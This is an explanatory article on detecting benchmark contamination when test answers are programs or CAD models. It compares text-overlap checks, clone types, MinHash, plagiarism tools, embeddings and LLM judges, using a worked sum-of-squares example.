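# Checking that test tasks are truly new when the answers are code, CAD models or other structured designs

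## Why text overlap fails for programs and designs

Developers test AI models to estimate how well they generalize, meaning how well they solve problems outside their training data. Such a test needs held-out tasks, which are absent from everything the model trained on. If a task was in the training data, the model may reproduce a stored answer, and a correct answer then gives little evidence of how the model will do on unfamiliar problems. Contamination is the presence in the training data of test tasks or their near-duplicates, which are items that count as the same or nearly the same as a test task under a stated definition. Decontamination removes such items from the training data or from the test.

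The problem is harder when the answer to a task is an artifact, meaning a structured output such as a program, a computer-aided design (CAD) model, a circuit or a molecule. The usual contamination checks compare text, but two people can write the same program or build the same solid in ways that share almost no text.

What contamination does to a score is simple arithmetic. Let c be the share of test tasks with a near-duplicate in training, p the model's accuracy on clean tasks and q its accuracy on contaminated ones. The score is then

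(1 − c) · p + c · q

which exceeds p by c · (q − p). Take a model that solves half of all unfamiliar tasks and 90% of those it has met before. On a test where one task in five is contaminated it scores 58%, and it outranks a cleanly trained model that solves 55% of unfamiliar tasks. (The formula assumes that a near-duplicate helps only on the task it copies. If it helps on the rest of the test too, p itself goes up, and the damage is larger.)

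At the extreme, c is 1. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained the open model Llama 2 7B directly on the test questions of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 100%. In real cases, the effect of contamination is less clear. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, but that contamination may have inflated the score. Anthropic also wrote in the same document that decontamination is "not an exact science".

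Test tasks can enter training data without anyone cheating. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, lists three routes: web pages that quote test items, synthetic data built from test problems, and public datasets that include a benchmark's test portion. Coding tasks can also get in because benchmarks and training sets often draw on the same tutorials, programming competitions and GitHub repositories, as Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *TRACER*.

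### The standard overlap checks

An overlap metric scores similarity by counting shared strings, words or tokens. A token is roughly a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The most common check looks for a shared n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes a search for 13-grams that occurred in both the test sets and the training data. OpenAI deleted each match from the training text, along with a 200-character window around it. In a later analysis, it labelled a test example "dirty" if the example shared any n-gram of the chosen length with any training document, and "clean" otherwise.

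OpenAI checked GPT-4's test data for contamination by matching substrings, a procedure quoted in Hugging Face's *Added Contamination Evidence from GPT4 Tech Report using String matching on GPT-4*. OpenAI removed all spaces and symbols from the test and training data, then picked three random 50-character pieces of each test example, or used the whole example if it was shorter. It counted a match if any piece occurred in a training document.

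Jaccard similarity gives a graded score where the other two checks give a yes or no. Turn each text into a set of distinct tokens, or of distinct n-grams, and divide what the sets share by everything they contain between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Add two numbers" and "add two integers" share two of their four distinct words, so J is 0.5. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0.

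*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the decontamination procedures that developers disclosed for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method that a developer named compares text, using n-grams of 10 to 20 tokens. Only the disclosure for Google's Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check, and it gives no method. A later report, *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), describes a similar text comparison, a scan of all training data for shared runs of eight tokens. Its removal log counts 197,149 matches between a benchmark item and a document, about 172,000 of them near-exact copies. The report acknowledges that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items, so these totals measure only copying, and contamination could be far more common.

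Even in ordinary prose, text-overlap checks can miss reworded copies and flag different questions as copies. Yang and colleagues reworded all of a GSM-8K problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, changing "lay 16 eggs per day" to "produce 16 eggs each day", for example, but keeping every number and the question the same. A 10-gram check found no match. They also show two questions about different group theory theorems from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Both offer the same four answers ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), and an n-gram check flags one as a copy of the other.

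A text check usually misses a prose item only when someone has reworded it. Code varies even without deliberate rewording, because two programmers who have never seen each other's work will write different code for the same task. Di and colleagues observe that one task may have many correct solutions with little syntax in common.

### The four types of clone

Software engineers have studied copied and rewritten code since at least the early 1990s, under the name of code clones. They sort clones on a scale of four types, which *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) sets out as follows:

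- **Type 1:** identical code, apart from white space, layout and comments.
- **Type 2:** identical structure, where names and literal values (fixed numbers and strings) may differ as well.
- **Type 3:** similar code in which someone has added, changed or removed statements.
- **Type 4:** code with dissimilar syntax that has the same or similar function.

Only Types 1 and 2 have clear boundaries. According to the survey, researchers disagree about how much text a Type 3 pair must share and how similar in function a Type 4 pair must be. *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection* (2023) also finds no single classification, since developers of detection methods may use their own definitions.

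*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025), a study of a clone benchmark with many wrong labels, compares competing definitions of code clones. In 1993, Carter and colleagues defined a Type 3 clone as very similar code with small changes that tailor it to a new function. Roy and colleagues' 2009 definition doesn't mention function and instead describes a copied fragment with changed, added or removed statements. For Type 4, Carter's group required identical function but not different text, while Roy's group required the same computation and different syntax. Neither Roy's definition of Type 3 nor a later one from 2014 limits how many statements may change, so there is no set point at which a heavily edited Type 3 clone becomes Type 4. Even with better definitions, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs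 whether they compute the same function.

### One task, worked through

A plain Python solution to the task "return the sum of the squares from 1 to n" appears below, followed by three programs to compare with it.

```python
# original loop
def f(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i * i
    return total

# renamed loop
def f(m):
    acc = 0
    for k in range(1, m + 1):
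        acc += k * k
    return acc

# closed formula
def f(n):
    return n * (n + 1) * (2 * n + 1) // 6

# even-squares loop
def f(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        if i % 2 == 0:
            total += i * i
    return total
```

The renamed loop is a Type 2 clone of the original. The closed formula n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 is a Type 4 clone because it gives the same result without a loop for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The two can differ for negative n. At n = −2, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns −1. The even-squares loop adds one statement, which makes it a Type 3 clone, but it solves a different task. For n = 4, the original returns 30 and the even-squares loop returns 20.

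For scoring, each name, number, operator, bracket, comma and colon counts as one token, including the two-character operators "+=", "==" and "//". Comments and indentation don't count. The original loop has 28 tokens, which form 26 trigrams (runs of three tokens). One trigram, the closing bracket and colon followed by "total", occurs twice, so 25 are distinct. The table compares the other programs with those 25.

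| Program | Clone type | Same task as the original? | Distinct trigrams | Trigrams in common | Jaccard score | Longest run in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed loop | 2 | yes | 25 | 7 | 7/43 = 0.16 | 5 tokens |
| Closed formula | 4 | yes | 20 | 6 | 6/39 = 0.15 | 6 tokens |
| Even-squares loop | 3 | no | 33 | 25 | 25/33 = 0.76 | 21 tokens |

Jaccard similarity ranks these programs in the wrong order. The closed formula solves the same task as the original but scores only 0.15, and four of the six trigrams they share come from the line "def f(n):", which any function with that name and argument would contain. The even-squares loop solves a different task but contains every trigram of the original. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the closed formula also flags the even-squares loop. At 0.8, a threshold that Spiesberger and colleagues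 include among their baselines, Jaccard similarity flags none of the three programs. A 13-token rule does worse, because it flags only the even-squares loop, the one program that solves a new task.

The 50-character check removes spaces and symbols, which shortens the original loop to 43 characters, so it compares the whole loop. It finds no match in the three other programs because none of them contains that string. But it also removes operators, so a loop that adds i + i where the original adds i * i shrinks to the same 43 characters and wrongly counts as an exact copy, although it computes n(n+1).

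Programs this short probably exaggerate the effect of renaming, since changing three names alters most of the trigrams. Renaming is also easy to undo by replacing every variable name with a placeholder, after which the renamed loop scores 1. The closed formula's text still differs after that step because it uses a different algorithm.

Both errors turn up in real training data. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a large dataset of industrial source code, reports a 13-token check of 404,720 files against the solutions of several coding benchmarks. The check removed 907 files, which matched only 10 benchmark tasks. One of those tasks, a generic way of splitting a list in PHP, accounted for 380 of the files. *CIDR* attributes most of the removals to near-matches on short common idioms rather than copied solutions. It explains that the files were removed anyway to favor recall (the share of true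 near-duplicates that a check finds) over precision (the share of its reports that are true). That seems sensible for cleaning, since it removes only 0.22% of the files, but 907 would be far too high as an estimate of how many files held copied solutions.

Text overlap can also miss programs that do the same job but are written differently. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, includes a task to flatten a nested list, so that lists inside lists become one plain list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and reverses the result at the end. In the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Spiesberger and colleagues found a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. They found many such pairs, and the published decontamination methods they tried missed nearly all of them.

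Comparing the task descriptions instead of the solutions does not solve this problem. Di and colleagues give as an example of identical tasks "Given a list of integers, return the maximum element" and "Write a function that finds the largest number in an array". The two sentences share only "a" and "the" out of 18 distinct words, which gives a Jaccard score of 0.11 on single words and 0 on trigrams.

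### The same problem in CAD

A CAD model usually comes with a construction sequence, the ordered modelling commands that build it. Typical commands include sketching a flat outline and extruding it, which means pushing the outline through space to sweep out a solid. Different sequences can produce the same solid. *MIRAGE-CAD* (Zhan, 2026) gives the example of a cylinder. A designer can draw a circle of radius 10 mm and extrude it by 30 mm, or draw a rectangle of 10 by 30 mm and revolve it about one of its long sides. The two sequences produce the same cylinder but share almost no commands or sketch elements, so a text check would treat them as unrelated.

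Text overlap can also produce false matches between CAD models. Extruding a circle drawn on the face of a block creates a peg if the command adds material and a hole if it cuts material away. The two command sequences can be identical except for that setting and the direction of the extrusion. Zhan makes the related point that a generated sequence may differ from the reference sequence without any error in the geometry, so how closely the commands match is a poor guide to how closely the shapes match.

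People who test models on programs or designs still need to know how to establish that their tasks are new to the model, when a near-duplicate may share no text with them. They also need to know how much undetected near-duplicates have already raised published scores. Neither question can be answered without a definition of "the same task", and the sum of squares example shows that people can disagree about that definition even for five lines of Python.

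## Deciding when two tasks count as the same

Seff, Zhou and colleagues (2021) had to decide what counted as a duplicate when they cleaned several million flat CAD sketches for *Vitruvion*. They write that some were duplicates "depending on the precise notion of duplicate adopted". Two sketches can look alike but differ in the order of the drawing steps, their position on the plane, or their constraints (rules such as "these two lines stay parallel", which govern later edits).

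The table gives five possible definitions, roughly from strict to broad. The test tasks are again the sum of the squares from 1 to n and the cylinder with a radius of 10 mm and a height of 30 mm. Each cell holds a training item that matches the test task under that row's definition but not under any definition above it.

| Definition of "the same" | Matching program in training | Matching CAD model in training |
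|---|---|---|
| Identical artifact | the same loop | the same circle, extruded by 30 mm |
| Same behaviour or same solid | the closed formula | a 10 by 30 mm rectangle, revolved about a long side |
| Same template, other parameters | a loop that adds cubes | a cylinder with a radius of 12 mm and a height of 50 mm |
| Training task contains or solves the test task | a program for the variance of the numbers 1 to n, which adds their squares on the way | the same cylinder with a hole drilled through it |
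| Same underlying skill | a loop that finds the longest word in a list | an L-shaped bracket, made by extruding its outline |

The order is only rough, because a broad definition doesn't always cover everything that a stricter one does. For example, the loop that adds cubes shares a template with the test task but doesn't contain or solve it.

### What each definition counts

Even a check for identical designs requires deciding which differences to ignore. *TraceCAD* (2026), a paper on repairing generated CAD models, normalizes each construction sequence, rounds its numbers to six-bit precision (64 levels) and counts two sequences as duplicates if the results match. Seff and colleagues centred and rescaled each sketch, rounded its coordinates to a 64 by 64 grid and kept one copy of each distinct sequence, which left 1.7 million sketches. Under their rule, a 20 mm square and a 200 mm square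 are identical, but the same square drawn from a different starting corner counts as new.

Both drawings of the square would count as the same under a definition based on the finished solid. That definition can also merge models that a designer would keep separate. Zhan points out that two constructions of the same cylinder may respond differently when someone changes their parameters, so they have the same shape but are different editable models.

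A check for "the same solid" might not compare the shapes themselves. *AutoBrep* (2025) describes a model that generates solids as B-reps, or boundary representations, which list a solid's faces, edges and corners. To clean the training data, its developers grouped parts by name, number of edges and corners, and types of surface. Within a group, they counted two parts as duplicates if their scaled areas and volumes differed by no more than 1%. This reduced about 3.1 million parts to 1.3 million. Moving a hole from the middle of a plate towards one corner changes none of those measurements, so the rule would treat two different plates with the same name as duplicates. It would also miss identical plates that have different names.

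One pipeline may use several definitions of "the same task". *IndustryForge-27B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial CAD, removed training samples with the same ID as a benchmark sample. For CAD scripts, it also compared syntax trees, which record a program's structure, and so caught copies with renamed variables. In another part of the data, it kept only samples with distinct geometry, as measured by Chamfer distance, the average distance from points on each shape to the nearest point on the other.

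Template definitions ignore the parameters. Some work on SQL, the standard language for database queries, uses this kind of definition. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) treats queries as the same if they are identical once anonymized, so a search for employees aged 30 matches a search for employees aged 40. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks the names of tables and columns, so a search for the names of employees aged 30 matches a search for the titles of books published in 1999.

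In *CADENA*, Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026) assembled a CAD benchmark and counted mirrored parts and parts with "minor parametric modifications" as duplicates. Some limit on the size of the change seems necessary. A washer and a long pipe have the same template, a cylinder with a hole through it, but few engineers would call them the same part.

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition includes training tasks that are harder or more general than the test task. *DVD* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, uses a narrower category called "variant contamination", which covers only training items that are logically equivalent to the test item but differ in surface form.

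A test task counts as a repeat if its solution is contained in a training task's solution, but not the other way round. If a training task asks for the variance of the numbers 1 to n and its solution adds up their squares, a model that learned it can also solve the sum of squares. If the variance is the test task and the sum of squares is in training, the model has seen only part of the solution. Spiesberger and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two items are near-duplicates, and told it to count the first case as a duplicate but not the second. Containment is common in CAD because parts are built step by step. In the modelling language of Kabisov and colleagues, every step leaves a complete solid, so a part built in twelve steps contains up to eleven simpler ones.

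Two artifacts can share a part and still have little else in common. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul criticize the clone benchmark BigCloneBench for counting two methods as clones if both, say, copy a file, even when that is a minor part of what each method does.

The broadest definitions count shared skills or ideas. For CodeForces, a set of problems from programming competitions, Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training problem as a duplicate if it supplies the insight needed to solve the test problem. Sharing a common technique, such as breadth-first search, is not enough. This rule is broader than their own definition of a duplicate, since a person can know the insight and still fail to solve the problem. They did not apply the rule to MBPP, so their duplicate rates for the two benchmarks measure somewhat different things.

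### Prompts and answers can repeat separately

A task consists of a prompt and an answer, and either can be in the training data without the other.

One SQL query can answer many English questions, such as "Which employees are 30?" and "List everyone on the staff aged 30". *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* found that the standard splits of three datasets kept each question-query pair in either training or test but let the same query appear in both. The paper argues that if every test query is in the training data, the model only has to match each question to a known query instead of writing one. It therefore proposes a "query split", in which no query may appear in more than one set. The same problem arises in CAD when a model trains on a scan of a part and then has to rebuild that part from a picture.

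The same prompt can also have different answers. "How many customers are there?" needs different SQL for two databases that store customers in different tables. A prompt such as "design a bracket for a 20 mm pipe" has many correct answers, so the bracket in the training data may be a different solid from the test's reference answer. If the test accepts any bracket that works, a model can pass by repeating the bracket it memorized from training, even though comparing that bracket with the reference answer would find no match.

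Some checks compare only prompts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. This can catch reworded requests, but it leaves out the reference answers, so it can miss tasks that have the same solution when their requests look unrelated. For artifacts, it seems safer to compare prompts with prompts and answers with answers, and to review a match on either.

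### What Rice's theorem rules out

The obvious definition is that two programs are the same if they behave the same way, but no general procedure can check this correctly for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem rules out such a procedure for any question about what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

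The proof uses an earlier result, that no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Suppose that a perfect checker for equal behaviour existed. Let f be the loop that returns the sum of squares, take any program a and any input i, and write a new program:

```python
def g(n):
    a(i)
    return f(n)
```

The new program, g, runs a on i, ignores the result and returns the sum of squares. If a stops on i, g behaves exactly like f; otherwise, g never returns anything. Checking whether f and g are the same would therefore tell us whether a stops on i. No procedure can do that for every a and i, so the perfect checker can't exist.

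This doesn't mean that every pair is hard. Let S(n) = n(n+1)(2n+1)/6, the closed formula for the sum of squares. It gives S(0) = 0, and

S(n) − S(n−1) = n²

which is exactly what the loop adds at step n. The loop and the formula therefore agree for every whole number from 0 upwards. It is easier still to show that two programs differ, since one input with different outputs is enough.

The usual way around the theorem is to test programs on a limited set of inputs. *SLaDe* (2023), a paper on a model that translates machine code back into source code, treats two programs as equivalent if their outputs match on a finite set of inputs, and counts a program that doesn't stop as a mismatch. A different output proves that two programs differ, but programs that match on every tested input may still differ on others. For example, a loop that adds the cubes of the whole numbers up to n and a loop that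 adds their squares return the same results when n is 0 or 1, but return 9 and 5 when n is 2.

Another method is to limit how many times a loop runs. *Faultless* (2026) says program equivalence is undecidable because of loops and recursion. It describes Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimizations by unrolling loops, or replacing each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. Alive2 can approve a change that alters what the program does, but it still finds many faulty optimizations.

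Restricted languages allow firmer answers. *Decidable Verification of Uninterpreted Programs* (2018) explains that automatic verification, which means proving that a program has a stated property, is possible in principle when the program's variables have only finitely many possible states. With unlimited whole numbers, verification is impossible in general, even if a program can only add one, subtract one and test for equality. *Peregrine* (2026) describes a language for processing network packets that is deliberately too limited to express every computation, along with an equivalence checker for any two programs in it. Polynomials are simpler still, because two polynomials of degree at most d are identical if they agree on d + 1 inputs.

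A plain construction sequence in CAD has no loops, so software can build both solids and compare them within a tolerance. If the dimensions are adjustable, one comparison covers only one setting. Zhan tested generated models by changing each declared parameter by 10% and 25% in both directions, to see whether the model still built and whether its shape changed. The same changes applied to two models would be a CAD version of running two programs on a finite set of inputs. (A CAD model written as a general Python program, with loops of its own, brings back the full difficulty.)

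### How broad the definition should be

If "duplicate" is defined broadly enough, almost no test task is new. Zhan removed four whole families of templates from the training data and tested on 2,923 parts from those families. For the typical test part, the training data still contained a part that used exactly the same set of operations. Zhan concludes that coming from a different family is a poor sign that a part's construction is new. But if all parts that share a set of operations count as duplicates, a test designer may have hardly any ordinary parts left to use. Code has the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate of every MBPP task in Olmo 3's training data, even without counting shared insights.

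Reusing known solutions is also a normal part of engineering. Seff and colleagues list several innocent reasons for repeated sketches: designers copy documents, follow the same tutorials, import parts from popular collections, or happen to design for the same purpose. Kabisov and colleagues add that engineers almost never reuse a part without changing its parameters. A test that excludes every variation on a known template would therefore leave out much of what engineers do.

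A narrow definition has the opposite fault, because it rewards recall. If a test designer removes only identical artifacts, a model can score well by recalling the most similar design from its training data and changing a few numbers. That ability may be useful, but it is weak evidence that the model can design a part unlike any it was trained on.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that developers may prefer to put all common tasks into the training data, since a model can be useful even if it generalizes poorly beyond them. They accept this but reply that developers should then state openly that training and test are not separate. They add that even a perfect ability to fill gaps between known examples may not equal the ability to handle truly unfamiliar ones. Their reply seems right to me about reporting, but it doesn't settle how often users need a model to handle unfamiliar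 examples.

Training data can also prepare a model for a test without containing duplicates of its tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" for any practice that applies knowledge of the test during training, such as adding question-and-answer data in the test's format. They don't consider this malpractice, unlike training on the test data, but it does distort comparisons between models. Among the 56 language models they studied, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones given the same amount of training computation by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM-8K. They then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM-8K. The remaining difference was small and not statistically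 significant.

That result alone could have other explanations, so they also tried to create the gap. They gave the extra training to one group of older models but not another, and a similar gap appeared. Further training for both groups closed it. When they rewrote two other benchmarks as multiple-choice tests, newer models gained an advantage they had not shown before. This suggests that practice with the format mattered more than memory of particular questions.

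Deleting duplicates would not remove this kind of advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task-relevant training before comparing them. This requires computation and suitable training data, and such data may not exist for a specialized design task.

Much of the dispute goes away once the person reporting a score says what it is supposed to show. A training item then counts as a near-duplicate if it could let a model pass the test task without the claimed ability. A tester who claims that a model understands new wordings of known database requests can allow the same queries in training and exclude only the same questions, but has to exclude the queries too if the claim is that the model can write new ones. Similarly, the training data can include a standard bracket's template if the claim is that the model can adapt the bracket to new dimensions. A claim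 that it can design unfamiliar kinds of part requires removing the template and any larger part that contains the test part. A company that only wants to predict how a model will handle its usual orders can leave repeats in the test, provided that they are as common there as in the orders.

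## Finding near-duplicate code

After deciding what counts as the same task, a tester has to deal with the number of comparisons. A thousand test tasks and a hundred million training functions make 10¹¹ pairs. Checking them all would take about 28 hours at a microsecond per pair, but about 3,200 years at a second per pair. In practice, fast detectors (procedures that decide whether two items are near-duplicates) usually select the pairs that slower detectors then examine.

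### Hashing normalized code

The detector that needs the least computation gives each function a hash, a short number computed from its text that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. Before hashing, the software removes comments and layout, replaces variable names with placeholders in order of appearance (v1, v2, v3), and replaces every number and string with another placeholder. It then looks up each test solution's hash in a table of training hashes. It processes each function only once, so computing time grows with the size of the corpus, not with the number of pairs.

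This finds Type 1 and Type 2 clones but misses a copy with even one added statement. It matches the original sum-of-squares loop with the renamed loop, but not with the closed formula or the even-squares loop.

Choosing a normalization step also means deciding which programs count as the same. For example, if one loop adds i ** 2 and another adds i ** 3, masking the numbers gives them the same hash. This is correct if the tester counts programs with a shared template as duplicates, but wrong if duplicates must behave the same way.

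Even light normalization can reveal duplicates. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) parsed 420 hand-checked MBPP programs and reprinted them in a standard layout without changing the names. Two of them duplicated other programs in the same benchmark.

### MinHash

MinHash, which Andrei Broder described in 1997, estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets without comparing the sets themselves. Let A and B be the trigram sets of two programs, with Jaccard similarity s. Put all possible trigrams in a random order, and for each program keep only the trigram that comes first. Every member of A ∪ B is equally likely to be the first of them all. If that trigram is in both sets, both programs keep it, and otherwise they keep different ones. Therefore

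P(both keep the same trigram) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = s

Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each program a signature of 100 entries. Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing all the signatures with each other. It cuts each signature into b bands of r entries and makes two programs a candidate pair if they agree on every entry in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability s^r, so they fail on all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b, and

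P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With b = 20 and r = 5, a pair with similarity s = 0.8 matches in any given band with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328. All 20 bands fail to match with probability 0.672²⁰ ≈ 0.0004, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996. That probability falls to 0.47 at s = 0.5 and 0.0064 at s = 0.2. But if ten million unrelated functions each had a similarity of 0.2 with a test solution, about 64,000 of them would still become candidates, so software normally computes the exact similarity of each candidate afterwards.

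MinHash has the same faults as Jaccard similarity in the sum-of-squares example. The even-squares loop becomes a candidate with probability 0.997, while the renamed loop and the closed formula each become one with probability 0.002. Masking all names and numbers before comparison raises the renamed loop's similarity to 1 but leaves the closed formula at 0.15 and the even-squares loop at 0.76.

MinHash can also miss a copy inside a much larger file. If a file with 1,000 distinct trigrams contains a copy of the original loop, which has 25, their similarity is 0.025, and the chance that MinHash flags the pair as a candidate is about two in ten million. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, reject whole-document comparison for this reason. A tester who uses MinHash should first split files into functions.

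Spiesberger and colleagues tried MinHash on the MBPP duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's training data. With a threshold of 0.8 and a 13-token check, it caught 0.00% of them. A pipeline that combined MinHash with Type 2 matching and CodeBLEU (a score based on shared n-grams, syntax and data flow) caught 0.21%.

### Syntax trees and token fingerprints

Plagiarism tools for programming courses have to deal with students who disguise copied code. *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, by Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), describes one such tool. Dolos works in five steps:

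1. It parses each file into a syntax tree.
2. It masks names, the contents of strings, and comments.
3. It writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens and hashes every run of k tokens.
4. It slides a window over w consecutive hashes and keeps the lowest hash in each window, a method called winnowing.
5. It scores two files by the runs of kept hashes that they share.

Winnowing discards most of the hashes but still detects every shared run of at least w + k − 1 tokens. Such a run contains a full window of w hashes, and winnowing keeps the lowest hash in each window, so the same hash is kept for both files. With k = 10 and w = 5, for example, every shared run of 14 tokens produces a matching hash. Because Dolos matches fragments, moving whole blocks of code around doesn't hide a copy.

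Dolos would match the renamed loop completely. It should also rate the even-squares loop as very similar, since only one statement is new, and find little in common with the closed formula. So it corrects for renaming but still ranks the other two programs in the wrong order.

Masking can also hide a duplicate. Riddell and colleagues found a near-copy of an MBPP solution in the Stack, a public dataset of source code, with most of its lines commented out. A plain text comparison scored the pair at 91 out of 100, but Dolos scored it at 0 because it ignores comments, which language models also train on. Dolos gave the higher score for another pair, an MBPP solution that checks whether all the items in a list differ and a similar function named is_simple(graph). That pair scored 93 on Dolos and 79 on text. Riddell and colleagues therefore take the higher of the two scores.

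They couldn't run Dolos on every program. They estimated that searching just the Stack's Python files for MBPP solutions would take 520,000 processor hours, or 59 years on a single core. Instead, for each task, they ran Dolos only on the 500 programs with the most similar text. This made the search feasible, but it could miss near-duplicates that the text comparison excluded.

*Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, by Ebrahim and Joy (2026), helps show how useful structure is for detecting copies as they become more heavily disguised. It compares several detectors on Java programs that people had copied and altered. The table gives the chance that a plagiarized pair scores higher than one that isn't plagiarized, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

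| Detector | Layout or comments changed | Names changed | Functions split or merged | Loops and conditions replaced | Decision logic rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolos | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.790 | 0.690 |
| JPlag (shared token runs) | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.739 | 0.650 | 0.514 |
| CrystalBLEU (n-grams, minus common ones) | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.727 |
| RUBY (dependence graphs, where possible) | 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.766 | 0.711 | 0.651 |
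| CodeBERTScore (embeddings) | 0.835 | 0.453 | 0.546 | 0.521 | 0.423 |

The first four perform much worse when the changes go beyond names, while CodeBERTScore is close to chance even when only the names change. These figures probably overstate how well the tools would work as contamination checks, because every plagiarized program started as a copy, whereas independent solutions to the same task have no common source.

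### Program dependence graphs

In a program dependence graph, each statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements if one uses a value that the other computes or determines whether the other runs. The graph leaves out the order in which statements appear. In the original loop, "total += i * i" depends on the loop header, which supplies i and controls how often the line runs, and on "total = 0", which supplies the starting value. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul note that the first paper on semantic clones, from 2008, defined them by matching parts of such graphs.

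Copying the loop and inserting an unrelated calculation between every two lines breaks up the shared token runs. The dependence graph still contains the original as a separate piece, since none of the new lines feeds into the total. Swapping two independent lines doesn't change the graph.

The renamed loop has the same graph as the original. The even-squares loop has one extra node, the test for evenness, which now controls the addition. A tool that requires an exact match would miss it, though one that accepts partial matches could still report it. The closed formula is a single return statement with no loop, so its graph has almost nothing in common with the original's. Dependence graphs handle rearranged code well, but they can't show that two different algorithms give the same answer.

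Searching for one dependence graph inside another can also take exponential time in the worst case, and building the graphs requires an analysis tool for each language. RUBY compares dependence graphs if it can build them, then falls back to syntax trees, and finally to tokens. In Ebrahim and Joy's results, it does worse than Dolos at nearly every depth of rewriting, but this is an imperfect test of dependence graphs because RUBY may have compared trees or tokens instead.

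### Code embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of code, so that similar pieces lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way. A tester embeds every function once, retrieves the nearest training functions for each test solution, and flags any whose similarity exceeds a threshold. In principle this can find Type 4 clones, and even matches across programming languages.

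A similarity threshold such as 0.8 means little until someone has checked a sample of pairs by hand for the particular embedding model. CodeBERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, gave nearly every pair in the study by Ebrahim and Joy a score above 0.99, plagiarized or not. It also cuts off programs after 512 tokens. UniXcoder, another code model, scored duplicates too low, and a threshold of 0.8 caught only 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had confirmed. When they used a newer and much larger embedding model, 60–85% of the pairs above 0.8 were duplicates.

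Embedding similarity scores for the sum-of-squares programs depend on the model, but the even-squares loop could easily score as closer to the original than the closed formula does. Ebrahim and Joy describe earlier work in which embedding scores barely changed after small edits that altered what a program did. Embeddings are more useful for ranking candidate duplicates than for deciding which ones are duplicates.

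### Asking a language model

An LLM judge reads both programs and a written definition of sameness, then answers yes or no. It is the only detector here that can apply almost any definition, including "the training task contains the test task". Spiesberger and colleagues tested their judge on 190 hand-labelled pairs from MBPP and CodeForces. It identified at least 96% of the equivalent or exact duplicates and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. When one task only contained the other, it missed 16.5% of the MBPP pairs and 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs. At a false alarm rate of 5.5%, searching 100 unrelated candidates for one test task could still produce five or six false duplicates, so they had a stronger model recheck each flagged pair.

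Judging whether two programs behave identically is a narrower question, and researchers have built several benchmarks for it. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, judging 78.0% of pairs correctly. The easiest category was programs with renamed variables, where the best score was 91.5%, compared with 84.2% for pairs that used different algorithms.

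Those scores are hard to interpret because many of the labels are wrong. Kachroo, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Functionally Equivalent or Not?*, checked 1,200 of the Python pairs by running the programs, which can disprove an "equivalent" label but not a "not equivalent" one. They found 216 wrong labels. In the category of different algorithms, 111 of the 200 "equivalent" pairs gave different outputs on some input. A judge that was right about every pair would therefore score at most 72% in that category, less than o3-mini did. *EquiBench* had labelled two programs as equivalent if a contest website accepted both, but these websites run only a limited number of tests.

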